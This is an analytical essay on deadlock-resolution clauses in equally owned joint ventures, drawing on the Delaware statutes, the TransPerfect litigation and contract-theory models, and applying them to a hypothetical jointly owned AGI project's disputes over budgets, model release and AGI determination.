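# Deadlock-Resolution Clauses in Joint Ventures, and Whether They Could Work in a Jointly Owned AGI Project

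## What a joint-venture deadlock is and what contracts say about it

A joint venture is a business that two or more independent partners own and control together. Companies form joint ventures to pool resources, share costs and risks, or gain access to markets and know-how they lack. Some ventures rest on a contract alone, and each partner keeps its own assets and makes its own decisions. Scherer (2018), in *Deadlock Provisions in Equity Joint Venture Agreements*, a law dissertation from the University of Cape Town, considers that form suitable mostly for short, single projects. For longer projects that need joint financing, partners usually set up a separate company and divide its shares. If two partners each hold half, neither can outvote the other, and a disagreement can leave the company unable to act. A deadlock occurs when a decision goes without the votes it needs for long enough to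 trigger the procedure set out in the contract.

Ankura, a consulting firm that advises on joint ventures, reviewed the 600 largest formed since 1990 in *Who's in Charge?* (2020) and found that 50:50 ownership was the most common structure. Chevron and Phillips chose it for their chemicals venture in 2000, as did NBC Universal and News Corp for the streaming service Hulu in 2007. Partners choose it when their contributions are roughly equal and neither will cede control, when regulation requires a local partner to hold at least half, or when neither wants the venture's figures in its own consolidated accounts. Ankura also found that 50:50 ventures last longer on average than others, but this is weak evidence of success because partners with no contractual way out also stay together.

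### Owners, boards and vetoes

A jointly owned company makes decisions at several levels. Managers run the daily business. A board, to which each partner names members, approves plans and budgets. The partners, as shareholders, make the most basic decisions, such as changing the agreement, admitting a new owner or dissolving the company. Scherer's model agreement, for a German company owned equally by a German firm and a South African firm, gives each partner one of the two managing directors and three of the six seats on the supervisory board. When the two partners' board members disagree, the vote splits three to three and the proposal fails.

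Contracts also give named partners vetoes over reserved matters, which are decisions the company cannot take without those partners' consent. Ankura examined 38 types of decision in 30 agreements for 50:50 ventures and found that almost all of the agreements required both partners to approve a broad range of them. All 30 required both partners' consent to amend the agreement itself. Of the 30, 87% also explicitly required both partners to approve a new partner, and the remaining 13% did so indirectly, since admitting a partner means amending the agreement. Owners of 40% to 49% had noticeably fewer vetoes, particularly over plans and budgets. Moving from 49% to 50% therefore gives a partner much more power to block decisions, but the other partner has the same power.

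Ties between equal partners are the most common source of deadlock, but Scherer lists three others. A minority shareholder can use a veto, one member of a larger group can vote against a proposal that needs unanimity, or a partner can stay away from meetings so that the company lacks a quorum, the minimum attendance for a valid vote. Scherer considers such a boycott the most serious of these because it can stop every decision at once.

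### The trigger and the process

A deadlock clause has two parts. One defines the event that sets it off, and the other lays down what happens next.

Drafters of the trigger have to decide how high in the company a dispute must rise before it counts as a deadlock. In one of Scherer's sample clauses, two managing directors who cannot agree on a material matter within 14 days may refer it to the supervisory board, and if the board cannot resolve it, it goes to the shareholders. This is an escalation ladder, a fixed series of steps, each with a deadline, that passes a dispute to more and more senior people. It keeps a disagreement about daily operations from starting a procedure that could end the venture.

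The partners also have to decide which disagreements count as deadlocks. A clause can cover every disagreement, only those above a certain sum (€500,000 in Scherer's example), or only "substantial" ones. Because "substantial" is vague, the partners may also end up disputing whether a disagreement qualifies. A closed list avoids that problem. Another sample clause lists failure to approve the annual accounts and failure to adopt a budget within three months of the start of the business year. A third approach lets either partner designate a matter as critical by giving notice before the discussion starts, which warns the other side what is at stake. The choice affects fairness as well as speed. A very broad trigger lets a rich partner turn a minor disagreement into a forced buyout that a poorer partner cannot afford to match, while a narrow one leaves some serious disputes without a procedure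 for resolving them.

The contract also needs a rule for partners who boycott meetings. It can treat absence from two successive meetings as a deadlock, but then a partner can trigger the clause just by staying away. Alternatively, it can let a second meeting with the same agenda go ahead without the absent partner. Scherer prefers this version because it forces both partners to attend, but concedes that many refuse it for fear that the other will pass resolutions alone. Finally, the parties have to decide whether a deadlock starts the procedure automatically or only when one of them gives notice.

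After the trigger, the contract may provide a way to reach a decision and keep the venture alive, or a way for at least one partner to leave. *Slow Dancing in a Burning Room*, a note by the American law firm AGG, gives a short example of the first kind for entertainment companies. The contract names a tie-breaker whom both members trust, and either member can start the process by written notice, including by email. The tie-breaker hears both positions, may ask for information, and gives a written decision that binds both members. If the named person will not serve, the members must agree on a replacement. This leaves a gap, because two partners who already disagree have to reach a new agreement before anyone can rule on the old dispute, and a partner who gains from delay can withhold consent. A contract can close the gap by letting an outside person or body, called an appointing authority,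 choose the replacement.

The company also needs a default rule for what happens while the partners disagree. Under the usual rule, last year's budget carries over, sometimes with an increase for inflation, until the board adopts a new one. Ankura found such a term in 30% of the agreements. The carryover keeps employees and suppliers paid, but it also gives a partner who is content with last year's budget less reason to compromise.

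### What 30 agreements contain

Ankura expected equal partners to have prepared carefully for tied votes, but found mostly standard terms in their agreements. The categories below overlap because one agreement can contain several mechanisms. The counts are calculated from Ankura's percentages.

| Mechanism in the agreement | Share | Agreements out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation to more senior people | 80% | 24 |
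| Binding arbitration (a decision by private judges) | 57% | 17 |
| Some tailored mechanism, such as budget carry-over | 43% | 13 |
| Exit through a buyout or dissolution | 27% | 8 |
| Mediation (a neutral helps, without power to decide) | 17% | 5 |

Nearly three-quarters of these ventures thus had no agreed way for a partner to leave because of a deadlock. The right to do so was no more common under equal ownership than in two-partner ventures with unequal shares, where Ankura found it in 28% of cases. The firm also doubts that ordinary arbitration suits partners' most common disputes, because the procedure is cumbersome. Those disputes are over budgets, investment and senior appointments. Only one agreement provided for the faster "baseball" form, in which the arbitrator must pick one side's proposal unchanged.

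These figures come from only thirty agreements. Even if those were a random sample of all 50:50 ventures, the true share with an exit right could be anywhere from about 14% to 44%. Ankura also sells advice on designing joint ventures, so it has a commercial interest in concluding that companies need more carefully tailored terms. The figures show which clauses the contracts contain, but not how often partners invoked them or whether they worked. They are good enough to establish that many equal partners sign without an exit right, but not to rank one mechanism above another.

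### When the contract has no answer

Partners without a deadlock clause can still negotiate. Scherer notes that economic pressure usually pushes them to some agreement eventually, though the business may suffer badly in the meantime. If they fail to agree, their remaining option is to go to court. Delaware, the US state whose company law many businesses choose, has two relevant rules.

Section 273 of Delaware's corporation law applies to companies with exactly two stockholders who each own half the shares. Delaware Corporate & Commercial Litigation Blog's *Chancery Grants Dissolution of 50/50 Joint Venture* (2018) describes it as a no-fault business divorce. The two must be engaged in a joint venture and unable to agree on whether to discontinue it or how to dispose of its assets. Either can then petition the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, to dissolve the company. If they cannot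 agree on a plan within three months, the court may appoint a receiver to oversee the process. Partners can opt out of this right, since the text in LegalFix's *§ 273 Dissolution of joint venture corporation having 2 stockholders* (2019) says it applies "unless otherwise provided" in the company's charter or in a written agreement between them.

Section 226 is wider and gives the court more choice. According to FindLaw's *Delaware Code Title 8. Corporations § 226*, any stockholder may ask the court to appoint a custodian, an outsider with powers over the company, in three situations. The first is that the stockholders are too divided to elect new directors. The second is that the directors are so divided that the business suffers or faces irreparable injury, and the stockholders cannot end the division. The third is that the company has abandoned its business. The custodian normally keeps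 the company running, and in the first two situations may liquidate it only if the court specifically orders it. Courts have often stopped well short of liquidation. Pileggi (2009), in *Delaware Chancery Court Appoints Custodian for Deadlocked Corporation*, reports a case in which two brothers owned a company equally and the court gave the custodian limited authority for a limited time.

The best-known use of section 226 went much further and involved TransPerfect, a translation company with more than 3,500 employees. Elizabeth Elting and Philip Shawe founded it in 1992. They were engaged until 1997 and stayed in business together afterwards. Elting owned 50% of the company, Shawe 49% and his mother 1%. The bylaws provided for three directors, but the founders never filled the third seat. In April 2012 their accountant sent them a draft agreement with a buyout clause, but they never signed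 it.

Chancellor Bouchard's 2015 trial judgment in *In re: Shawe & Elting LLC* describes how a company can deadlock while it prospers. Revenue reached $471 million in 2014, and the company had no debt. But by late 2012 its founders, Shawe and Elting, were each blocking what the other wanted to get something in return, which Shawe called "mutual hostaging". In one exchange he threatened to freeze all accounts and close the company over a small office in Montpellier, whose cost he put at $20,000, and Elting gave in. The conflict spread to profit distributions, staff bonuses and legal bills. The company had made no acquisitions since 2013, although acquisitions had generally brought in 16.5% to 20% of annual revenue.

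Elting sued in May 2014. She could not use section 273, because the mother's single share gave the company three stockholders. Section 226 did not provide quick relief either. *Chancery Refuses to Appoint Temporary Custodian for Deadlocked Company* (2014), on the Delaware Corporate & Commercial Litigation Blog, reported that the court refused in December 2014 to appoint an interim custodian before trial. After a six-day trial and failed mediation, Bouchard considered leaving the founders to themselves, appointing a custodian to break their ties, or ordering a sale. He rejected a permanent tie-breaker because the founders were relatively young and the court might have had to supervise the company for decades. In August 2015 he ordered a sale, with the custodian serving as third director until it was complete.

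Delaware's Supreme Court upheld that order in February 2017. In *Shawe v. Elting*, Justice Seitz (2017) wrote for the majority that courts should order a sale reluctantly and after considering milder remedies, and that the trial court had done so. Justice Valihura dissented, arguing that section 226 does not expressly allow a court to make stockholders sell their shares and that no court had previously used it to order a sale over a stockholder's objection. The majority answered that the statute lets the court "otherwise order" and that Shawe had raised the point too late. Because the lateness alone was enough to defeat his argument, the case is weaker authority for forced sales than its outcome suggests.

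The sale took most of 2017. The custodian approached about 97 firms, and 65 signed confidentiality agreements (Bouchard, 2018, *In re: TransPerfect Global, Inc.*). The last two bidders were Shawe, who had fought the auction from the start, and the owner of TransPerfect's leading competitor. Shawe won, and Elting was to receive about $287.2 million after tax. Elting, who had requested the sale process, then objected to its result. The court approved the deal in February 2018, almost four years after she had sued, and the Supreme Court affirmed in May. A news report on the website of TransPerfect, which Shawe now owns, put the price at $770 million. The legal process separated the partners and kept the business whole, but it also denied them control over the choice of buyer, the timing and the terms, and opened the company to outside bidders.

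### Two partners and an AGI project

The same problem could arise in a company formed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people. Suppose A supplies the laboratory, researchers and methods, and B supplies the money and computing power. Each owns half of the project and appoints three of its six directors. The directors disagree on three questions.

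The partners disagree on next year's budget because A wants to train a much larger model and B will not pay for it. They can compromise on the amount, or last year's budget can carry over. But if the cost of training has risen, carrying over the budget may in effect mean deciding not to train the new model.

One partner considers a finished model safe enough to sell, and the other wants more tests. The model stays unreleased as long as the board is tied, so the partner that prefers to wait gets its way without winning a vote.

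They also disagree on whether a model counts as AGI under their contract. Suppose that B loses the right to sell the project's models once the project reaches AGI. Deciding that the model counts would then help A and hurt B, and the decision depends on how a technical definition applies to test results. A trigger based only on a sum of money would cover the budget dispute but could miss this one, although far more may depend on it.

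When they write their contract, A and B can choose among four broad ways to resolve a deadlock. They can keep negotiating, at ever more senior levels, until they agree. They can give one partner the last word, either generally or on listed subjects. They can have a neutral person or panel decide. Or one partner can buy the other out and decide alone.

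## The case for leaving partners to settle it themselves

Partners who negotiate until they agree keep the vetoes they bargained for, and any clause that lets someone else decide takes some of that power away. *Breaking Joint Venture Agreement Deadlocks* (Nadorff and McNeal, 2020), a survey by two lawyers at Mayer Brown, cites an objection even to a deciding vote that alternates between the partners, which is that equal owners expect an unfettered veto "regardless of whether that right ultimately proves to be judicious".

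An easy way to end a deadlock may also weaken the partners' reason to compromise. If partner A expects a neutral third party to decide in its favour next month, it has little reason to offer partner B anything today. The Irish law firm Mason Hayes & Curran suggests that the prospect of deadlock may be the strongest pressure to settle, so partners might deliberately leave compulsory buyouts out of the contract. Other partners include a shotgun clause mainly as a deterrent. Under this clause, one partner names a price and the other must either buy or sell at that price.

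### How a missing exit can increase effort

Comino, Nicolò and Tedeschi (2010) model this argument mathematically in *Termination clauses in partnerships*. They study two firms whose contributions no court can verify, such as the quality of the researchers each sends. Each firm pays the full cost of its own contribution but receives only half of the resulting gain, so both contribute too little. In the simplest version of the model, set out in a 2005 draft, each firm invests exactly half of what would be best for the two together.

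If the project fails, the firms must divide what is left, such as technology that only one of them can use. A termination clause sets the price, so the transfer itself costs nothing. Without a clause, the firms have to bargain. Only the firm that can use the technology knows its value, and it is tempted to understate it. The other firm must sometimes refuse a low offer and go to court, because if it always accepted, the first firm would always make one. The risk of legal costs makes failure more expensive, so both firms work harder to make the project succeed.

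Suppose, in the model, that success is worth $100 million, the leftover technology is equally likely to be worth $20 million or $60 million, and a lawsuit costs $10 million in total. Firms that would succeed 75% of the time with a termination clause would then succeed about 80% of the time without one. Roughly four failures in ten would end in court, but joint profit would still rise by about 1%. If effort were twice as costly, the chance of success would rise only from 37.5% to about 40%, and joint profit would fall by about 3%. Under these assumptions, leaving out the clause raises joint profit only when the project already succeeds at least about two-thirds of the time.

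The firms could undo the commitment by adding a clause later, after they have invested but before they know whether the project will succeed. Comino and colleagues argue that the firms may fail to agree on one. One firm may already know what the technology is worth to it, so the other takes any price that firm proposes as a sign that it expects a bargain, and refuses.

British Telecommunications and AT&T used similar reasoning when they left a termination clause out of their venture Concert to demonstrate their commitment, according to press coverage that Comino and colleagues cite. This shows that the argument has influenced a real contract, but not that it made anyone work harder. Partners may also leave out such a clause because talking about a break-up can sour a deal, or because drafters cannot foresee every way in which a venture might end. Ankura attributed the missing exit rights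 in its sample to poor preparation.

Exit terms can distort investment too. *Partnership dissolution, complementarity, and investment incentives* (Li and Wolfstetter, 2010) models two partners with complementary skills who build a business, after which one of them finds a new opportunity. They should separate only if the other partner's skills are useless for that opportunity. Under a shotgun clause, however, the partner who found it can name a price based on what the business would be worth to the other partner alone, which leaves out both the opportunity and the value of working together. A partner who buys at that price keeps all the profit from the opportunity instead of half, and so may force a separation even when the two would earn more together.

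The partners foresee this when they invest. They may invest too little because they expect to separate, or so much that separation is no longer worthwhile. In two numerical examples in Li and Wolfstetter's 2004 draft, the partners invest about 21% less than would be best in one and 60% more in the other. In the draft, letting the second partner veto the separation can correct both errors, but that partner may then veto every separation, including those that should happen. The published abstract makes only the weaker claim that the article discusses whether a veto may restore efficiency.

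Other economists disagree about the value of mutual vetoes. Schmitz, at the University of Cologne, concludes from his model that giving both partners a veto cannot be the best way to encourage investment. Blonski and Herbold (2024), in *Partnerships based on Joint Ownership*, find that joint ownership gives the best incentives to cooperate only under certain conditions. Fershtman and Szabadi (2020), in *Efficient Resolution of Partnership Disputes*, start from the premise that ending a partnership is not always the efficient way to resolve a dispute. That favours giving partners a chance to settle, but not leaving them without a way out forever.

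The commitment argument does not account for cases like TransPerfect. In Comino and colleagues' model, both firms learn at the same time whether the project will succeed, and continuing is profitable for them if it will. TransPerfect was succeeding and its founders had no agreed exit, yet they blocked each other's decisions in order to extract concessions. Fear of a costly separation may encourage partners to build a good business, but it does not resolve their disagreements about how to run it.

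### What happens on the ladder

An escalation ladder gives the partners several chances to settle before anything drastic happens. It begins when one partner tells the other in writing which decision has failed and what it wants, which starts the first deadline. Under Nadorff and McNeal's model clause, a partner that misses the 15-day limit for giving notice cannot use the procedure for that vote. If the partners do not settle within another 15 days, the complaining partner can ask an expert whether the decision really is essential to the company. If the expert says it is not, that partner pays the expert's costs, which makes it expensive to escalate minor quarrels.

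Many ladders include a cooling-off period, during which neither partner may take the next step. It gives people time to calm down and to compare the current offer with what will follow if they refuse it. Nadorff and McNeal want a final cooling-off period just before a forced buyout, when a mistake would be hardest to reverse.

The people running the project usually negotiate first. They know the facts and can often find a technical compromise, such as a smaller experiment that would answer the question for less money. But they may have caused the quarrel, and their budgets or reputations may depend on the result.

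The dispute then goes to the chief executives. Small (2025), in *Joint Ventures In The Clean Energy Sector*, notes that lawyers call this a "gin and tonic" clause. He argues that senior people who have stayed out of the quarrel can often take a more practical view. Chief executives also have more to trade. They can offer a supply contract, a larger share of later revenue or support in another venture, while a project head can offer only changes to the project.

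If direct talks fail, a mediator can meet each side separately, look for terms both might accept and propose a settlement. The partners can reject the proposal, or accept it and sign a binding agreement. Nadorff and McNeal quote the view that mediation is useful when the parties are motivated to compromise and may be fruitless when they are hostile and entrenched. Mason Hayes & Curran believe referral to senior management often works, but give no count of successes and failures.

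Escalating a dispute to more senior people removes personal quarrels and widens the range of possible trades, but it does not change what each company stands to gain or lose. If a proposal would cost B its main source of income, B's chief executive has as much reason to refuse it as B's project head. Escalation also does not help when there is nobody more senior to ask, as with TransPerfect's founders.

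Moving a dispute upwards can even make it harder to settle. *The Joint-Decision Trap* (Scharpf, 1988), a study of German federalism and the European Community, describes how Germany's federal and state governments tried to agree on a common education plan. The first drafts were ambitious, but they needed the approval of nine of the eleven state prime ministers, who could not agree. Officials kept weakening the plan to win support, existing policies stayed in place, and the governments abandoned the attempt in 1982. The dispute was ideological from the start, and the politicians at the top had party positions to defend.

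### The default decides who gains from delay

While the partners escalate a dispute, the default rule applies. A tie normally blocks a one-off proposal, such as buying another company. For continuing activities, the contract can let the work carry on despite a tie, for example by carrying over the existing budget.

Partners can also agree on a plan while they are still on good terms. Ankura suggests a business plan for the first two to five years that commits both partners to provide money, technology and services. In a venture that develops technology, the contract can require the partners to provide the next instalment of capital when the project reaches a listed milestone. A partner then needs the other's consent to stop the project, whereas under a carried-over budget it needs consent to expand it.

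Partners can also agree to a sole-risk clause, which Ankura found in 12% of equal ventures. If the board rejects an investment, the partner that wants it can go ahead alone and bear the costs and liabilities. The clause works only if the partners can separate the new activity from the rest of the business. An oil company can drill an extra well at its own expense. It would be harder for A to train a model alone if the training needed the venture's computers and unpublished methods, and an accident with that model could also harm B.

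In his main argument, Scharpf describes a "joint-decision trap" that shows why the choice of default matters so much. When governments first consider a joint policy, each can refuse and continue on its own, so they agree only if each expects to benefit. Once the policy exists and they cannot easily leave, it stays in force unless they all agree to change it. A single government that prefers the policy can then block any change, even after the original reasons for it have disappeared. The governments may also have given up the power to deal with the problem separately.

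His best example is the European Community's farm policy. The member governments guaranteed farmers prices far above world levels, and farmers produced more than anyone would buy at those prices. Spending on these guarantees rose from more than 6 billion ECU (the Community's accounting currency) in 1976 to 16.5 billion in 1984. Even the modest reforms of that year came only after Britain threatened to leave and the farm budget was nearly bankrupt. German regional aid followed a similar course. When unemployment in old industrial areas became worse than in many subsidised rural ones, the states could not agree to move the money, so the federal government paid for extra programmes.

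Scharpf distinguishes bargaining, in which each side protects its own interests, from problem solving, in which the sides look for the best way to reach a common goal. Problem solving is easier if the partners have already agreed how to share the costs and benefits. Otherwise, each can hold out for a better share by blocking a sensible proposal. His evidence comes from governments, which have voters and ideologies as well as budgets, and he chose his cases to explain a pattern rather than test it. The logic still applies to two companies when both must consent and neither can easily leave.

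Drafters can reverse the default outcome of a deadlock so that delay hurts the partner it would otherwise favor, as diplomats did with the "snapback" of sanctions on Iran, but this only shifts the advantage to the other partner.

### The three ties of A and B

An escalation ladder has a good chance of settling the budget dispute over A's larger model, because the chief executives can change the amount, spread the spending over time or give B a larger share of later revenue. Delay favors B if last year's budget carries over, but it favors A if a pre-agreed plan releases money when the current model passes certain tests. That kind of milestone plan would suit this project better than a budget that rises with inflation, because training costs can grow much faster than prices. But it can commit B to paying for a project that has become more dangerous or less promising than either partner expected.

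The dispute over releasing a finished model is about evidence as well as money. The project heads can list the tests that would change the reluctant partner's mind and run them while the release is on hold. A default of "no" favours the partner that wants to wait. But if a tie after release means "carry on", a partner that finds a dangerous fault cannot withdraw the model unless the other agrees, even if the same concern would have blocked its release. To avoid this, A and B could agree that a model stays on sale only while both consent, but either could then threaten to withdraw it to win an unrelated argument.

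The ladder is weakest when the partners disagree about whether a model counts as AGI. Whoever negotiates, B would still lose its right to sell the models if the answer were yes. If the contract continues as before until both agree, B gains from delay and can keep asking for more tests. If a tie counts as a yes, A has the same advantage. The chief executives could agree on a payment to B, but the amount would depend on the technology's future value, which neither can estimate well. Scharpf warns about technical questions like this one, whose answers also divide the money. He suggests that disputes in which one side's gain is the other's loss may be better settled by shared rules or adjudication than by bargaining.

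### Is there time to talk?

Suppose A and B allow 14 days for cooling off and talks between project heads, 30 days for the chief executives and 30 days for mediation. The whole process would take at most 74 days, which is short for an ordinary joint venture. The model clause by Nadorff and McNeal, who say drafters may shorten its periods, allows up to 225 days before the partners submit bids to buy each other out.

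AI developers may find even 74 days long. METR, which tests AI systems, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) found that this length had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) gave a slower doubling time of 4.2 months for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. At those rates, task length grows by roughly 50% to 80% during a 74-day ladder and reaches between three and six times its starting level over 225 days.

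These figures describe the industry's leading models on a limited set of tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. The figures do not prove that a project loses the same proportion of its value while its board argues. Its researchers can keep working, and a rival may have delays of its own. But test results and cost estimates from the start of a dispute may be out of date by the end. Five consecutive disputes that each went through the full escalation ladder would also take slightly more than a year.

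A and B could shorten the steps to a few days for urgent matters, since two chief executives can meet immediately. But they would have less time to cool off, and a mediator would have little time to understand the technology. Arbitration afterwards would add further delay.

Whether a decision can wait therefore depends on what happens in the meantime.

| Decision | Default under which it can wait | Main cost of waiting |
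|---|---|---|
| Salaries, suppliers and existing security work | Carry on | Spending that no longer fits the project's needs |
| A much larger training run | No new run | Lost ground to rivals |
| First release of a model | No release | Lost revenue and delayed benefits to users |
| Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that let others run it | No publication | Slower outside research |
| Continued sale of a model with a suspected serious fault | Pause sales | Lost revenue and disruption to customers |

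A pause is safe only if it covers the source of the danger. If the partners worry that a model could break into computer systems, keeping it from customers does not help much while staff still give it wide access inside the company. A pause on new training can also do harm if the project needs a better model to fix a weakness in one that people already use.

Some decisions cannot wait for an escalation ladder, whatever default applies while the partners disagree. If intruders are copying the model, someone must be able to disconnect the computers within minutes, and the partners can argue later about when to reconnect them. The dispute over whether a model counts as AGI is less urgent, but every day of delay transfers money or control to one partner, who therefore has no reason to hurry.

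## The case for giving one partner the last word

A contract can cut the delay by letting one partner break ties on the board. If A's chair has a casting vote on the budget, the dispute over the larger model is settled at the meeting where it arises. Nobody has to hire a mediator, explain unpublished research to an outsider or wait for a deadline to pass. The arrangement also makes it clear who is accountable for the result. Ankura lists unclear accountability among the reasons companies fear equal ownership.

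Supporters would give the last word to the partner that knows most about a subject or has most to lose from a bad decision. Ankura considers this justifiable where one partner has special technical expertise, or where the venture's assets are so closely tied to that partner's own business that they create a special risk for it. On that reasoning, A would decide how to train a model and B would decide how to run its data centres.

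### Why control should follow the investment

Grossman and Hart's *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986) defines ownership as the right to make the decisions a contract leaves out, since no contract can list every future decision. Suppose a publisher orders a fixed number of books and then discovers that a second print run would be profitable. If the contract does not mention a second run, the owner of the printing press decides whether to print it and can use that power to charge more.

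*Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart's Nobel lecture (2017), explains how control affects investment. A power company wants to build a plant beside a coal mine, but its contract cannot specify every impurity in the coal. Years later the mine could supply high-ash coal and demand a high price for anything better. If the company expects this, it may build farther away and pay more for transport. If it bought the mine, it could safely build next door. But the mine's manager would then need permission to try a better method and might lose part of the gain, so she would have less reason to look for one. The power company should own the mine only if its investment matters more than her ideas.

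In *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (1990), Hart and Moore extended the theory to many people and assets and concluded that no more than one person should have a veto over an asset. This is a direct argument against 50:50 control. Suppose A and B both need the project's computers, each could replace the other at a fixed cost, and they bargain over the profits later. The table shows how much of the gain each partner can expect to keep from its own extra investment. The first row applies Hart and Moore's formula to mutual vetoes, and the other rows come from their example.

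| Who controls the computers | A keeps | B keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Both, each with a veto | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| A alone | All | 1/2 |
| A majority of A, B and an outsider | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| A or B, chosen by a coin toss | 3/4 | 3/4 |

Giving A control doubles A's reward for investing without reducing B's, because B needed A's agreement anyway. The coin toss spreads the reward more evenly. A rotating chair has a similar effect if the partners invest before they know who will hold the chair when the investment pays off.

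An AGI project may not fit these assumptions. In Hart and Moore's model, who controls the assets doesn't matter if neither partner is replaceable, since nothing works without both. Hart and Moore also assume that people invest in their own skills, and they note that joint ownership may be better when two people build a physical asset together. A trained AI model resembles such an asset because it keeps working after the researchers who built it leave.

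The theory supports single control as a way to encourage investment, but it does not show that single control is the best way to break a tie. The partners in its models always reach an efficient agreement, and control affects only how they divide the gain. Hart concedes that the theory cannot explain why partners would waste value after they have invested, unless one of them is short of money. Even the argument about investment can fail. In *Moral Hazard and the Property Rights Approach*, Schmitz finds that if effort after the investment also matters and is hard to observe, it may be better for the partner that did not invest to own the asset.

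### What the clauses look like

A casting vote usually covers daily business. In Scherer's model clause, the chief executive must first try to reconcile the managing directors. If that fails, the chief executive may break the tie, but only in good faith and in the interests of running the company efficiently.

Ankura describes a Middle Eastern chemical venture that gives the board chair a casting vote on mid-sized spending. The vote covers revisions of 5% to 10% to the approved operating budget and capital projects worth $1 million to $3 million. The partners take turns appointing the chair, switching each year. The board can therefore settle a dispute over a $2 million project immediately, but neither partner can use the vote to transform the company.

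A golden share, as Ankura uses the term, gives one partner a casting vote on certain subjects. In one biofuels venture, a partner contributing substantial local assets would agree to the deal only if it had extra voting rights over planning and funding for those assets. In a Chinese car venture, the European partner had similar power through its control of the sales committee, which chose and managed dealers. This let it protect its brand without controlling the factory.

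Partners can also separate votes from ownership. When Shell and the Brazilian company Cosan formed Raízen in 2010, they divided it into several ventures, which they owned equally. Shell had 51% of the votes in the one that ran refineries and filling stations, and Cosan had 51% in the one that made biofuels from sugar. The partners in MillerCoors, an American brewing venture, split the economic rights 58:42 but had equal votes, which made ties possible where ordinary shareholder voting would have avoided them. Ankura explains that such partners want a partnership of equals even though their contributions differ in value. States can also have unequal votes. The satellite organisation Intelsat used weighted voting, and one proposed AGI project would give the United States 52% of the vote.

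Another approach is to leave more decisions to the venture's managers. Ankura found that 61% of the agreements it analysed did not specify who makes decisions the contract doesn't mention, and suggests adding a sentence that gives managers all such day-to-day decisions. But managers may pursue their own plans and play the owners off against each other. Scherer adds that delegation prevents deadlock only if the managers are independent of both partners. In the AGI project, most people qualified to manage the research would come from A, so delegation would give A the last word even if no clause granted it.

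A sole-risk clause lets the willing partner invest alone. Scherer's version still requires the other partner's consent, which that partner may not unreasonably withhold, so the two may argue about what is reasonable. The contract must also settle whether the separate project can use the venture's technology and staff, and at what price. Ankura suggests a licence and commercial rates.

The partner that stayed out may want to join once the project succeeds. A related clause in Scherer's dissertation, written for ventures with more than two partners, allows this in return for 200% of what the others spent. If A had spent $500 million on a training run, B would have to pay it $1 billion. This makes it expensive for B to wait for the results while A takes the risk. But if the joint company carries out the project, both owners can still bear a loss, and the company needs separate accounts to give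 the profits to only one of them.

### Rotating the chair between A and B

Suppose A and B extend the chemical venture's rotation to every tied vote, with A appointing the chair in odd years and B in even years. Over ten yearly budgets, each partner has the last word on five. If A uses its year to cut every project that B favours, it can expect B to do the same the next year, so both partners have a reason for restraint.

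Even if each partner decides five budgets, they may have unequal power. If spending grows by 10% a year, B's five budgets contain about 52% of the money. If it doubles every year, they contain two-thirds. Keeping the chemical venture's limits would reduce the problem but leave the largest disputes unresolved. With a $1 billion operating budget, the chair could decide revisions of $50 million to $100 million, and a much larger model might cost far more.

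Rotating the chair each year works badly when an approval cannot be undone. Suppose A wants to sell copies of a model that customers can run on their own computers, and B wants to keep the model private. B can refuse while it holds the chair, but A can approve the sale when its turn comes, and the company cannot get the copies back. The partner that wants to release the model therefore wins within about a year, however good the other's reasons are.

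A chair may also act sooner than it would like because its term is about to end. Suppose A's term ends in December, and tests that finish in March would prevent an expected $100 million in losses but delay $60 million in revenue. Waiting for the tests would leave the partners $40 million better off, or $20 million each. But A expects B, as the next chair, to hold the model back for the whole year, which would cost $240 million in revenue. After subtracting the $100 million in avoided losses, the partners would be $140 million worse off, or $70 million each. A therefore releases the model in December without the tests, although both partners would have preferred March.

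A could use its casting vote in December to approve a release in March if the tests found no fault, but B could reverse the decision when its turn began in January. If the contract prevented such reversals, each partner would try to make as many advance decisions as it could before its term ended. Scherer warns that partners with a rotating vote may delay or accelerate decisions "without objective cause". Rotation suits decisions that recur and that the next chair can correct. A and B would have to exclude irreversible releases from it, so each could again veto the decision that worries them most.

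### Majority control under another name

A permanent casting vote would end the contest over timing, but its holder would control the company. Scherer considers such a vote usually inappropriate for shareholders' meetings and supervisory boards, because one of two equal owners could then make all the important decisions. The holder's duty to act in good faith does little to reassure the other partner, since the holder can honestly believe that what suits it also suits the company. The vote also leaves the disagreement unresolved, and the partner that loses may cooperate less afterwards.

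Grossman and Hart's theory explains why an owner's promise of restraint is weak protection. An owner might want to promise to intervene only when this benefits everyone, but it cannot make that promise binding, because residual rights cover the situations that nobody could describe in advance.

General Motors' venture in Shanghai shows how much can depend on a small change in votes. When GM needed cash, it sold 1% of the venture to its Chinese partner, SAIC, for $85 million, giving SAIC 51%. The Truth About Cars' *Unlocking The Secrets Of GM's Golden China Share* (2011) quotes a press report saying the sale gave SAIC the right to approve the budget, future plans and senior management. A GM executive replied that the partners already worked that way, and GM said the sale would help SAIC include the venture's earnings in its own accounts.

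GM later paid $119 million to return to equal ownership. Gardner Business Media's *SAIC Finalizes Sale of 1% of Shanghai Venture to GM* reports that the partners also split the business into an equally owned unit, which controlled budgets, products and the choice of top executives, and a sales unit, in which SAIC kept 51%. According to Just Auto's *GM buys back 1% stake in joint venture*, the price was $82 million more than the stake's share of net assets, so GM paid more than three times book value. Some of that premium would reflect expected profits, since a successful carmaker is worth more than its net assets. The purchase suggests that GM cared more about equal control than its earlier reply implied, but it does not show how much of the price was for control.

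Supporters answer that limiting the last word to listed subjects keeps it from becoming general control. Shell's 51% of the votes in fuel retailing did not let it outvote Cosan on biofuels. This worked on paper because the partners could put the two businesses into separate ventures. When partners cannot separate their activities, they may also disagree about which subject a decision falls under. If A controls research and B controls spending, an expensive experiment falls under both, and a tied board has to decide which one applies.

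### Can the partners list AGI decisions separately?

Suppose B has the last word on the budget and on releases, while A decides whether a model is safe enough to release. B could cut the computing time available for safety tests, and A could refuse to approve the model until B restored that time. The refusal would block the release and the revenue meant to fund next year's budget. The partners could therefore still deadlock, even though each has the last word on its own subjects.

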